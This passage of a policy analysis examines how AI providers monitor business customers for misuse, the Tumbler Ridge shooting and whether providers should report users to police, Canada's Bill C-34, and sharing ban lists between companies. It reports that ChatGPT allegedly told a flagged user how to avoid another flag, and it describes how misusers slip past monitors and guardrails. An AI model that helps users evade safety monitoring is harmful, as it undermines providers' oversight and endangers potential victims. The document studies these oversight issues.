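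The bank's reviewers also have to be at work. If they don't check until the following Monday, OpenAI can still act on its own signal. Under EFS, Anthropic's real-time classifiers might block the program on Wednesday, but if they miss it, the thief may be able to continue through the weekend.

### When the customer is the problem

The bank wanted to catch the thief, but a front company that had bought access to attack others would learn from the same Safety Case that the monitor had noticed something, and could change its methods. OpenAI's design handles this situation better because OpenAI also receives a signal and can cut the customer off without its cooperation.

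Anthropic's main protection is to be selective about who gets the system. Organisations must apply, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. Vetting should keep out most front companies, but it does less to prevent misuse by people inside a respectable one. At a bank, for example, the security team is the right recipient for an alert about a junior trader misusing the model, but if the head of security is misusing it, the alert may go to that same person.

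Honest customers may also fail to read their alerts. Help Net Security tells security managers that the queue is "now yours to staff". A large bank can staff it at night, but the small company behind r.lindqvist's app may have nobody whose job is to read alerts. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes a similar point about OpenAI's system in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that zero retention moves the work of investigating to the customer.

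Companies already have tools that partly address this objection. Safety Cases can feed into the software that collects a firm's other security alerts, so an existing team would see them. A firm that ignored one would also have a record of the warning in its own storage, and a regulator or a victim's lawyer could ask for it. That gives customers a reason to read their alerts, although some might prefer to delete them.

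OpenAI has a different difficulty, because it must decide what to do about a signal it can't check. Gogia thinks the approach is feasible, since security teams have worked with derived indicators for a generation. He summarises the design as the customer holding the case and OpenAI holding the alert. But if an alert about a hospital is wrong, OpenAI sees only a category and a severity, and it can either restrict a tool that doctors are using or leave a possible attacker alone.

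The hospital can then share the text to clear itself. OpenAI presents this as the customer's choice, but a hospital that needs its access back has little choice. Customers with the most sensitive material will also be the least willing to share it, so OpenAI will learn about its false positives mainly from customers with less to protect. OpenAI could reduce the harm by warning customers first and restricting access only if they don't respond, except when the signal suggests immediate danger.

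Private Safety Processing keeps an exception from OpenAI's existing zero data retention terms, under which OpenAI staff review images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* also treats such material separately from other misuse. There are good reasons not to leave these images to the customer, who might be the offender. The exception covers images, not text, so it wouldn't affect the insulin question. But a provider that can set aside one kind of content as it arrives could set aside other kinds if a law required it, and customer-held keys wouldn't prevent that.

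### What outsiders can check

The Next Web noted in August that, until OpenAI's white paper appeared, nobody outside the company could check its claim to trace patterns without any employee reading the text. Gogia also considers verification the hard part. He points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something about that behaviour. Customers therefore need to know what the monitor stores as well as where the prompts are. A note such as "asked about remote access on Tuesday" would reveal a good deal even after the prompt was deleted.

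*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that people who send private data to an AI service deserve to know where the company stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. Anthropic is clear about where the data is stored, but its documentation is confusing about how long it is kept. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners retain copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. Yet Anthropic's manual lists EFS as a form of zero data retention and still contains the two-year exception for flagged text under zero data retention. It is unclear whether that exception applies to EFS. A bank should settle this in its contract, because the dispute was about flagged text.

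EFS also doesn't cover some features. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new jobs sent through its batch service, so that limit is obvious, but it doesn't reliably block every other uncovered feature. For example, if a bank's developer has Claude run code on Anthropic's servers, Anthropic may keep data from that session for up to 30 days, and the developer may not be warned that EFS doesn't cover the request.

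Cloud companies add their own terms. According to an undated page in AWS's manual, eligible customers have zero data retention on Bedrock until 31 December 2026, after which all traffic will be stored for up to 30 days for automated checks. The page describes customer-held keys and storage as planned, but Pogorelec lists Bedrock among the services where EFS is already available. Bedrock customers should find out before January 2027 whose storage will hold their traffic.

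Outside inspection could settle some of these doubts. On 16 November OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Private Safety Processing would fit that description, but it isn't clear whether the assessors will examine it. Confidential computing could also let customers check which program is reading their archive. Tetali counts software updates among the challenges of such designs, and customers would presumably have to check the program again after each update to the monitor.

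### Consumers and employees

Neither system covers people who use a chatbot through a personal account. Axios reports that Private Safety Processing excludes personal ChatGPT plans, whether free or paid, and Anthropic designed EFS for organisations. The idea would be hard to extend to individuals because it needs an organisation between the provider and the user that is willing to act against the user. A private person has no security team, and someone planning a poisoning would delete the only full alert if it came to them.

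That organisation may not be one the user would choose. Anthropic says it is working to support other companies' products when they serve eligible customers. If r.lindqvist's app company qualified, the insulin question would be stored in that company's cloud account, and the company would control the keys and access rules. This would protect r.lindqvist from curious staff at Anthropic but not from curious staff at the app company, which might have weaker security.

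At work, the business customer is the user's employer, which can sack them. EFS gives the employer alerts about its staff and the archive needed to understand them. Employers can also export records of how staff use Claude through Anthropic's Compliance API. Anthropic advertises that this activity will appear in the dashboards a security team already uses. Activity logs go back six years. Transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, are available for six years unless the employer sets a different period or has zero data retention for those sessions. For Anthropic's developer platform, the Compliance API does not supply the conversations themselves.

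Employers have monitored email and file transfers for years, and many employees know that a work account isn't private. The categories Anthropic lists for EFS are fairly narrow. An analyst who told Claude about suicidal thoughts would probably not trigger a Safety Case, because the monitor screens for serious misuse such as cyberattacks. The conversation would still be in the employer's archive, and the employer decides who can open it.

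A whistleblower has more to fear from the alerts. An engineer who has found evidence of fraud at the bank might ask Claude how to copy the files before somebody deletes them, and a monitor could flag this as the start of a data theft. A reviewer at Anthropic would have no stake in the fraud, but under EFS the alert goes to the bank. The bank could limit the harm by letting only a small security team open the archive and by sending alerts about possible whistleblowers to an outside lawyer. In Europe, the GDPR would also require the bank to justify the monitoring and tell staff about it. But Anthropic leaves the access rules to the customer, and a bank that is hiding a fraud has little reason to write strict ones.

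## The case for reporting dangerous users to the police

If a user seems to be preparing to kill people, the provider can close the account, but the user can still carry out the plan. Many people therefore want providers to tell the police, and some want the law to require it. Their main example is a school shooting in Canada by a user whose account OpenAI had flagged, reviewed and banned eight months earlier.

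### Tumbler Ridge

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

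The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, then used a second account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return missed her. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home and six people at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia, and then killed herself. She also injured about 25 people, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then told the police about it.

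Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February, and O'Leary wrote the letter two days later. OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags violence. O'Leary added that OpenAI's newer criteria would lead it to refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI had begun revising those criteria "several months ago", which must mean before the shooting. If it had then checked its earlier bans against the new criteria, it might have referred Van Rootselaar in time. O'Leary mentions no such check.

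By July, families were suing OpenAI in California (AFP, *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs joined in early September, bringing the total to 37 claims against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province and the local school board filed their own suit on 21 September. No court has ever applied the duty at the centre of that suit to an AI company, as Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

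Three days later the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public account of the chats' contents. Its reporter, Mark Follman, said he had reviewed "significant portions" of the history of both accounts, though his article does not disclose its sources (The Canadian Press, *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026). According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), Follman reported that Van Rootselaar had written long fantasies about mass killing, discussed firearms and explosives, and uploaded graphic images. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but it also reportedly explained why OpenAI had flagged the first account and suggested how to avoid another flag.

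OpenAI is fighting the lawsuits and had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). In November it argued that "conversations with AI" deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games, and asked the judge to keep the chats sealed (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The judge refused to seal them entirely and allowed only narrow redactions. On 7 December, OpenAI again asked for dismissal and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

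| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the first account without telling the police | O’Leary | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI's detection system missed the second account when she returned | O’Leary | OpenAI admits it |
| Staff wanted to tell the police and the company's leaders refused | British Columbia's lawsuit; an earlier Wall Street Journal report | Allegation, untested in court |
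| ChatGPT suggested how to avoid another flag | Mother Jones | Reported from undisclosed sources |
| ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and, on over 500 occasions, suggested professional help | OpenAI's motion, quoted by Bot Mutiny | OpenAI's claim, untested in court |
| OpenAI's guardrails flagged chats on the second account | Follman put this question to OpenAI | OpenAI has not answered |

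Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the allegation about the company's leaders. If it is true, people who had read the chats saw the danger and were overruled, which would call for a change in who decides. If it is false, trained reviewers read the chats and did not think they met the test for reporting, so the test or the training would need to change.

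On either version, the June 2025 decision did not go wrong for lack of records. Software found the chats, a person read them, and OpenAI could still identify the account eight months later. Longer retention would matter more for the second account, because OpenAI can recognise a returning user only if it has kept some record of the first account.

OpenAI offers the 1,800 refusals as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. But they could also support the plaintiffs, since that many refusals to one user is an unusually strong warning sign. Its strength depends on which account received the refusals and whether they created any record that a reviewer would see.

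### What counts as imminent

Before the shooting, OpenAI said publicly that it might refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. It handled self-harm separately. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* reported that the announcement angered many users. After the shooting, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint.

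The current test is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and OpenAI says a user can meet it without discussing a target, a means or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases.

The new wording makes referral easier in two ways. First, in June 2025 OpenAI looked for planning, which a reviewer can point to in a chat. It now looks for risk, which is a judgement about a person that two careful reviewers could disagree on. Second, the wording still includes "imminent", but the word seems to mean less than it did. OpenAI says it would now refer Van Rootselaar's account, although the attack came about eight months after the ban. Either the chats showed some urgency that the reviewers missed, or OpenAI now treats a danger as imminent when nobody can say whether it is days or months away. The second reading would be hard to reconcile with the American emergency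 exception, which covers disclosures that cannot wait.

Other companies' published terms also allow referrals. Anthropic tells users in its privacy policy that it may disclose their data to government authorities, a clause that mattered in the Heppner case. DeepSeek promises to report suspected illegal behaviour, a much lower threshold than danger to life. That could cover tax evasion and, under Chinese law, some political speech.

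### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026, a little over two a day, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users, which doesn't look like mass reporting.

The figure is hard to interpret beyond that because OpenAI did not state which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. It promises a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of those numbers.

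In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests from governments, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It went to the authorities more often in three months than governments asked it for content in the previous six months. The comparison is rough, since one request can cover several accounts and a referral need not include a whole chat.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One concerned a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other, according to Rijo, concerned a farmer in Brazil, aged 36, who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his son, aged eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay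 away from his son. Those dates put the arrest in June, so the referral was not one of the 200 referrals.

The farmer's lawyer says his client is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's questions, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police may have been unable to tell whether the farmer or the chatbot raised the subject of killing, or whether the two were writing a story. A provider that refers a user to the police also chooses which part of the record they see. Sending the surrounding conversation would expose more of the user's life but could also clear an innocent person.

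### The comparison with therapists

The usual model for a duty to report comes from a California case. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's supreme court held that when therapists know, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to somebody, they must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning the victim or calling the police. California later narrowed the duty to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

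People don't normally have a legal duty to protect one stranger from another. Therapists are an exception because of their relationship with the patient and what they learn through it. Supporters of a duty to report can argue that AI providers are in a similar position. Users confide in chatbots, sometimes as they would in a therapist, and the provider may be the only organisation that knows about a threat. At OpenAI, trained people already decide whether a case warrants a referral, so a duty would not require the company to start judging its users.

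The Tumbler Ridge attack is also an argument against relying on bans alone. When OpenAI bans a user for violent prompts, the ban alerts the user but not the potential victims, and the user can then open another account and be more careful. The police can find out things that a provider can't, such as whether the person has a gun or has threatened anyone before. A mistaken police visit might frighten an innocent person, but that is a much smaller harm than missing an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people.

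A legal duty to report could also make the decision depend less on a company's interests. A provider has reasons not to report, since a referral might anger its users or publicize its product's involvement. If British Columbia's allegation is true, the duty would have strengthened the position of the employees who wanted to call the police.

OpenAI told the court that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". Its argument is reasonable, because a therapist meets the patient, asks follow-up questions and may know the family, while a reviewer reads text from a stranger and cannot ask whether it is fiction. Therapists also owe their patients confidentiality, and the duty to warn is an exception to it. ChatGPT users have no equivalent protection, and they would still have none if a court gave chatbot companies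 only the duty to warn.

The therapist's test might also pick out the wrong people. The insulin question from r.lindqvist names Daniel Reyes, so it arguably has an identifiable victim, although r.lindqvist may be a novelist. Public descriptions of Van Rootselaar's first account mention gun violence but no named target. A duty with the same limit as the therapist's might therefore have covered r.lindqvist and left the Tumbler Ridge decision to OpenAI.

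### Wrong doors, and a way round the judge

The first objection is that many of the people reported would be harmless. When real attackers are rare, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms, and human review removes only some of them. Unwanted thoughts of hurting the baby are fairly common among new parents, and a parent horrified by them might describe them to a chatbot in alarming words. A visit from armed officers could make things much worse for that parent. People who expect such a visit may also stop asking for help, like the students who hid suicidal thoughts from counsellors.

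Fines for missing a case would make this worse, because companies would report whenever they were in doubt. American law already requires companies to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Software can match an image against known abuse images, but there is no equivalent check for an intention to kill. A duty to report violence would therefore be harder to apply accurately and more likely to produce reports about innocent people.

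A referral also creates copies of the record that the provider's deletion rules don't cover. Suppose the provider reports r.lindqvist to the FBI, which passes the report to the Swedish police, and r.lindqvist turns out to be a nurse. The provider may delete its copy within a month or two, but both police forces would still have theirs. The nurse would have to ask each force separately, under different laws, to correct or erase its copy.

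Privacy advocates worry most about warrants. American police normally need one to read someone's chats, but the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies. A provider can therefore search its users' chats on its own initiative and give police what it finds without involving a judge. Even if each referral is justified, software checks everyone's conversations for crime without a court's approval.

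A defender of referrals can reply that a hotel cleaner who finds a bomb doesn't need a warrant to call the police. The police may still need one to search the suspect's home or, if the suspect is a chatbot user, to obtain the rest of the chats. The comparison works well when a provider occasionally discovers a threat by chance, but it is weaker when the provider runs classifiers over every message, because the cleaner found the bomb without searching the rooms.

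If a statute required providers to search chats for threats and report them, a defendant could argue that the provider was acting as the government's agent and needed a warrant for the search. A court that agreed might exclude the chats from the trial. This is one reason why the American law on child abuse requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to look for it.

A duty limited to what the provider already knows would avoid that problem, but it would give companies a reason to learn less about what users say in their chats. A provider could escape the duty by cutting its human review, or by processing chats in an enclave it can't see into, as Meta has done with Incognito Chat. A duty would also be hard to apply to people who use the provider's model through another company's app. The provider may know r.lindqvist only as user 7f3a91, and would need the app company's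 help to give the police a name.

The case for a duty to report is strongest once a human reviewer has concluded that a user is probably dangerous, because there are few such cases, somebody has read the context, and not reporting is hard to defend. But such a rule would have helped in June 2025 only if the reviewers thought the account met the threshold and somebody overruled them. OpenAI maintains that the reviewers concluded it did not.

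### Telling a parent or a friend

OpenAI also sends some warnings to people other than the police. Parents who link their account to their teenager's cannot read the chats, but OpenAI may notify them in rare cases when its software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The notice is sent by email, text message and push notification, and contains only what the parent needs to help keep the teenager safe. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user may need extra support.

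Notifying a parent or nominated contact is less coercive than a police visit, and a parent can often judge a strange message better than an officer can. These notices suit self-harm better than violence against others, because an adult planning an attack is unlikely to nominate someone who would intervene. They reach a teenager's parent only if the accounts are linked. The contact might also be the intended victim or the person the user is afraid of, and a notice to a parent could do more damage than a police referral if the user is in danger at home.

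### Bill C-34

Canada's main legislative response is *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would regulate social media and chatbots and had its first reading on 10 June 2026. It would not require chatbot companies to report anyone to the police. After the Mother Jones article, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another one, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*.

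| Section | What it requires | Does it apply to chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Preserve removed content that incites violence or promotes terrorism, with related data, for one year, then destroy it | No, only to social media |
| 51 | Interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human crisis help | Yes |
| 52 | Take any further measures that regulations prescribe for the same situations | Yes |
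| 58 | Disclose the criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and details of the notifications made | Yes |

Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person. The service must immediately direct the user to crisis help that suits the situation, is available at that moment, and lets the user talk to a human. This could help somebody who is wavering. It would probably do little to stop a determined attacker, who can ignore the referral or avoid it by asking only the insulin question, without mentioning an intention.

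Under section 52 of the bill, regulations could prescribe other measures for users who express such intentions, which might include calling the police. If so, the government could create a duty to report without returning to Parliament, although a company would probably challenge it in court.

Section 58 would fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's figure of 200. Each chatbot operator would have to tell a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, how many times it notified the police about a risk of death or serious injury, which agencies it notified and the circumstances. The operator would also publish a version without the circumstances or anything else that could harm an investigation. But operators would not have to count the cases they considered and decided not to report, so OpenAI's decision about Van Rootselaar would not have appeared in the numbers even if the section had been in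 force in 2025. Operators also would not have to report how many notifications turned out to be mistaken.

The bill protects employees who raise concerns, but it might not have helped anyone who disagreed with that decision. An employee could complain to the Commission about the company's compliance and ask it to keep their name confidential. But the company would have no duty to notify the police, so deciding not to notify them wouldn't in itself break the Act.

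Section 41 would require a social media company that removes a public post inciting a school shooting to keep the post for a year, but the bill sets no retention period for the same words typed to a chatbot. The difference is defensible, because the public has seen the post and the chat was private. Still, the bill would not stop a chatbot company from deleting evidence of a threat, or require it to destroy that evidence after a year.

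The House of Commons Heritage Committee had one day of public testimony on the Safe Social Media Act left as of 5 December and will turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, said he was open to amendments, and the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. The main proposals concern the timing of an age limit for social media accounts, addictive design and the definition of hate speech. Miller has also considered covering gaming platforms. None of these proposals concerns police notification.

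Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne gave evidence to MPs on 1 December. *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill* (Collins, 2026) reports his view that C-34 could operate alongside a separate bill on children's exposure to online pornography. That view does not show how he would weigh a chatbot user's privacy against a report to the police.

### Where the law already requires a report

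The European Union already imposes a duty of the kind that Bill C-34 omits. Under Article 18 of its Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes as well as past ones. The Act imposes no general obligation to monitor users or search for such information.

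A hosting service is one that stores information at a user's request. A saved chat history seems to fit, but it is less clear that a live conversation does. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the law covers at least some of its services.

If the duty applies to the insulin question, a reviewer's note that r.lindqvist "appears to be planning to kill D. Reyes" would probably trigger it, though the label "violence, medium" alone probably wouldn't. The note is also the part of the record most likely to count as criminal-offence data under the GDPR, so the company might have to send it to the Swedish police promptly and then justify keeping its own copy.

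California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, is closer to section 51 of the Canadian bill. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services, but does not require them to call the police.

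## The case for sharing abuse signals between AI companies

OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar but failed to recognise her when she opened a second account. If she had gone to Claude or Gemini instead, Anthropic or Google would have had no way to recognise her, because only OpenAI had a record of the ban. A referral to the police probably wouldn't have changed that, since the police don't normally tell AI companies which users to refuse.

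Misuse is even harder to notice when it is spread over several providers. If the poisoner asked one provider about insulin, another about post-mortems and a third about Daniel Reyes's shifts, none of them could connect the questions, however long they kept their records. Supporters of sharing therefore want AI companies to exchange abuse signals, such as a banned user's hashed email address or a description of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a guardrail).

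### What AI companies share now

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as narrow in scope. It covers three subjects:

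- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks
- threats, which the Forum defines as attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks

"Threat" here means a threat to the model. The insulin question is a threat to Daniel Reyes, so it doesn't obviously belong under any of the three headings. Neither do the chats about gun violence on Van Rootselaar's first account.

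The exchanges that members have reported are mostly about methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year after the agreement, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. But the agreement could also cover information about people. Its examples include "potential threat actors", and the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists "threat actor profiling" among the permitted uses. A profile of a hacking group could describe only its habits, or it could include the email addresses it signs up with. The Forum has not announced that members exchange the identities of individual users. The full agreement isn't public, as the web forum comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, so outsiders can't check.

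OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to protect their business. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), they have begun sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own model. Detecting this probably requires some account information, since a single question from a distiller looks like anyone else's. It is unclear whether they share account details or only descriptions of the traffic to look for.

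Published threat reports are a less formal way to share abuse signals. The Forum has helped notify researchers at other companies about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and about jailbreaks that Anthropic published. A competitor that reads such a report can search its own logs for the same pattern, if it still has them.

The Forum says that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at its members, but it gives no figures. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that the sharing mechanism was in place (Meserole, 2026). Figures are available for two similar schemes that social media companies set up earlier.

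### Terrorist videos and child abuse

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database of hashes of terrorist content. When a member company finds an attacker's video, for example, it adds the video's hash to the database without sharing the video. Other members check the hash against their users' uploads, and each decides what to do about a match. The database held hashes of 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts in 2024, according to GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2024* (2025).

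GIFCT also coordinates its members when an attack has a significant online component. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that the organization did this 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, along with Roblox, TikTok, GitHub and three others.

GIFCT members have to agree on what counts as terrorist content, which is harder than computing a hash. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes a working group that re-examined the criteria for inclusion and worked with a terrorism research consortium to recommend ways to make the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to adopt the recommendations during 2025.

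Lantern, a programme against the sexual exploitation of children, is closer to what AI companies would need because it also shares information about people. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023 on a platform that Meta had built. It works like this:

1. A company finds child exploitation on its service, acts against the account and, if the activity is illegal, reports it to the authorities.
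2. It uploads a signal, which may be a hash, a web address, a keyword, a username or an email address. It adds a tag for the type of abuse, a severity, and a note on whether it has reviewed the case.
3. Another company picks out the signals that are relevant to its own service and looks for matches.
4. If it finds one, it investigates under its own rules and decides whether to act.
5. It can then tell the other companies whether the signal was any use.

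Thirty-five companies, including OpenAI, take part, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. Police forces, governments, charities and researchers cannot join. Banks and payment companies can receive signals but not contribute them.

The Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* breaks down that year's signals by type. Almost half were web addresses and about a third were hashes. There were also 52,761 account details, such as usernames and email addresses, and 367 keywords and prompts for generative AI. The table combines the report's totals with those in the *Lantern 2025 transparency report*.

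| | 2024 | 2025 | Total, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signals | 296,336 | Nearly 1 million | 2,047,982 |
| Accounts that other companies acted against | 102,082 | 31,504 | 164,575 |
| Web addresses that they removed or blocked | 135,077 | 27,646 | 163,112 |
| Pieces of content that they removed | 7,048 | 17,778 | 26,119 |

Companies shared more than three times as many signals in 2025 as in 2024, but acted against fewer than a third as many accounts. The new signals may have been weaker, or may have concerned offenders who had no accounts elsewhere. Companies may also have counted differently, since only ten of them supplied the 2024 figures. The totals don't show how many of the banned users were innocent.

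A small trial in 2024 gives better evidence that sharing identifiers can work. One platform noticed that some offenders kept opening new accounts, posting abuse material and telling viewers to contact them elsewhere under particular usernames. It passed the confirmed usernames to a second platform, which investigated and acted against 73.5% of them. The first platform had solid evidence, and the offenders had advertised their own accounts on the second. Someone whom OpenAI bans for asking about poisons is unlikely to advertise their accounts on other services.

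### Why a hash can't catch a reworded prompt

Lantern has two kinds of hashes. An exact hash, such as MD5, changes completely if a single pixel of a video changes. A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like. One of these, PDQ, reduces an image to 256 ones and zeros. Shrinking or compressing the picture alters only some of them, so software can recognise a copy by counting how many differ. This only works for pictures that somebody has already found. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* warns that previously unseen abuse is harder to detect, particularly when people make it with AI.

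Prompts are nearly always new, so exact hashes rarely match them. "How much insulin would kill an 80 kg man?" and "At 80 kilos, what dose of insulin is fatal?" mean the same thing but have different hashes. Software can instead convert each sentence into a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. Comparing these lists would match the two questions, but it would also match versions written by a novelist or a nurse. Unlike an image of child abuse, which is illegal whoever sends it, the insulin question is dangerous from only a few of the people who ask it.

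AI companies would therefore have to share something other than the words:

| Signal | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A banned user's hashed email address, phone number or payment card | Concerns a particular person, who can get a new email address |
| Method | The trick of wording that got the insulin question past a guardrail | Doesn't show who is using it, and helps misusers if it leaks |
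| Behaviour pattern | An account that asks about a software flaw, then about remote access, then about copying files | Fits security testers as well as thieves |

Jailbreak methods are the easiest abuse signals to justify sharing, because a company can describe a jailbreak without identifying anyone. A competitor can then fix its guardrail the same day and stop users neither company knows about. But a better guardrail won't help with someone like Van Rootselaar, whose conversations were alarming because of what they suggested about her. To warn another company about her, a company would need to share an identifier.

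### Comparing two ban lists without showing them

If a company shares its ban list with a competitor in the obvious way, by hashing every email address, the competitor could still identify people on it. It could hash millions of addresses from old data leaks and see which ones match, including those of people who had never used its own service.

Private set intersection avoids most of this. It is a family of techniques that let two organisations find the entries their lists have in common while keeping the rest secret. Google uses a version of it to warn people that their passwords have leaked.

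Suppose provider A has banned Ana, Ben and r.lindqvist, and provider B has banned r.lindqvist, Dee and Eli. The two agree on a rule that turns each email address into a number. Each then chooses a secret power, 3 for A and 5 for B. To "lock" a number, a company raises it to its secret power, divides the result by 47 and keeps the remainder. Ana's number is 5, so A cubes it to get 125 and divides by 47, which leaves 31.

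| Entry | Number | After its own provider's lock | After both locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's list: Ana | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| A's list: Ben | 10 | 13 | 40 |
| A's list: r.lindqvist | 7 | 14 | **3** |
| B's list: r.lindqvist | 7 | 28 | **3** |
| B's list: Dee | 6 | 21 | 2 |
| B's list: Eli | 15 | 43 | 30 |

1. A sends B its locked numbers: 31, 13 and 14.
2. B adds its own lock and returns the results in the same order: 41, 40 and 3.
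3. B sends A its own locked numbers, 28, 21 and 43. A adds its lock and gets 3, 2 and 30.
4. A compares the two sets. Only 3 appears in both, and it came third in A's list, so B has banned r.lindqvist too.

The match works because the locks can be applied in either order. Cubing a number and then raising it to the fifth power gives the same result as raising it to the fifth power and then cubing it. A doesn't learn that B banned Dee and Eli. B learns how many people A has banned, but not who they are, unless A chooses to share the match. With numbers this small, either company could work out the other's secret by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that this is impractical.

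Comparing two companies' ban lists has limited value, because both companies have already banned anyone who appears on both lists. It would be more useful for one company to compare its current customers with the other's ban list, since it would then learn if it is serving someone the other has banned. This comparison works the same way but takes more computing.

The technique finds only exact matches, so it misses a user with a new email address. A dishonest company could also pad its list with addresses it was merely curious about and learn which of them its competitor had banned, though limits on list length and outside audits would make this harder. Finally, the match doesn't show why B banned r.lindqvist, which could have been for planning a murder or for sharing a login.

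### Privacy and competition law

Under the GDPR, a company that tells a competitor about a ban is processing personal data, even if it sends a code instead of a name, and it needs a legal basis. The stricter rules on criminal-offence data would apply to a note that r.lindqvist "appears to be planning to kill D. Reyes".

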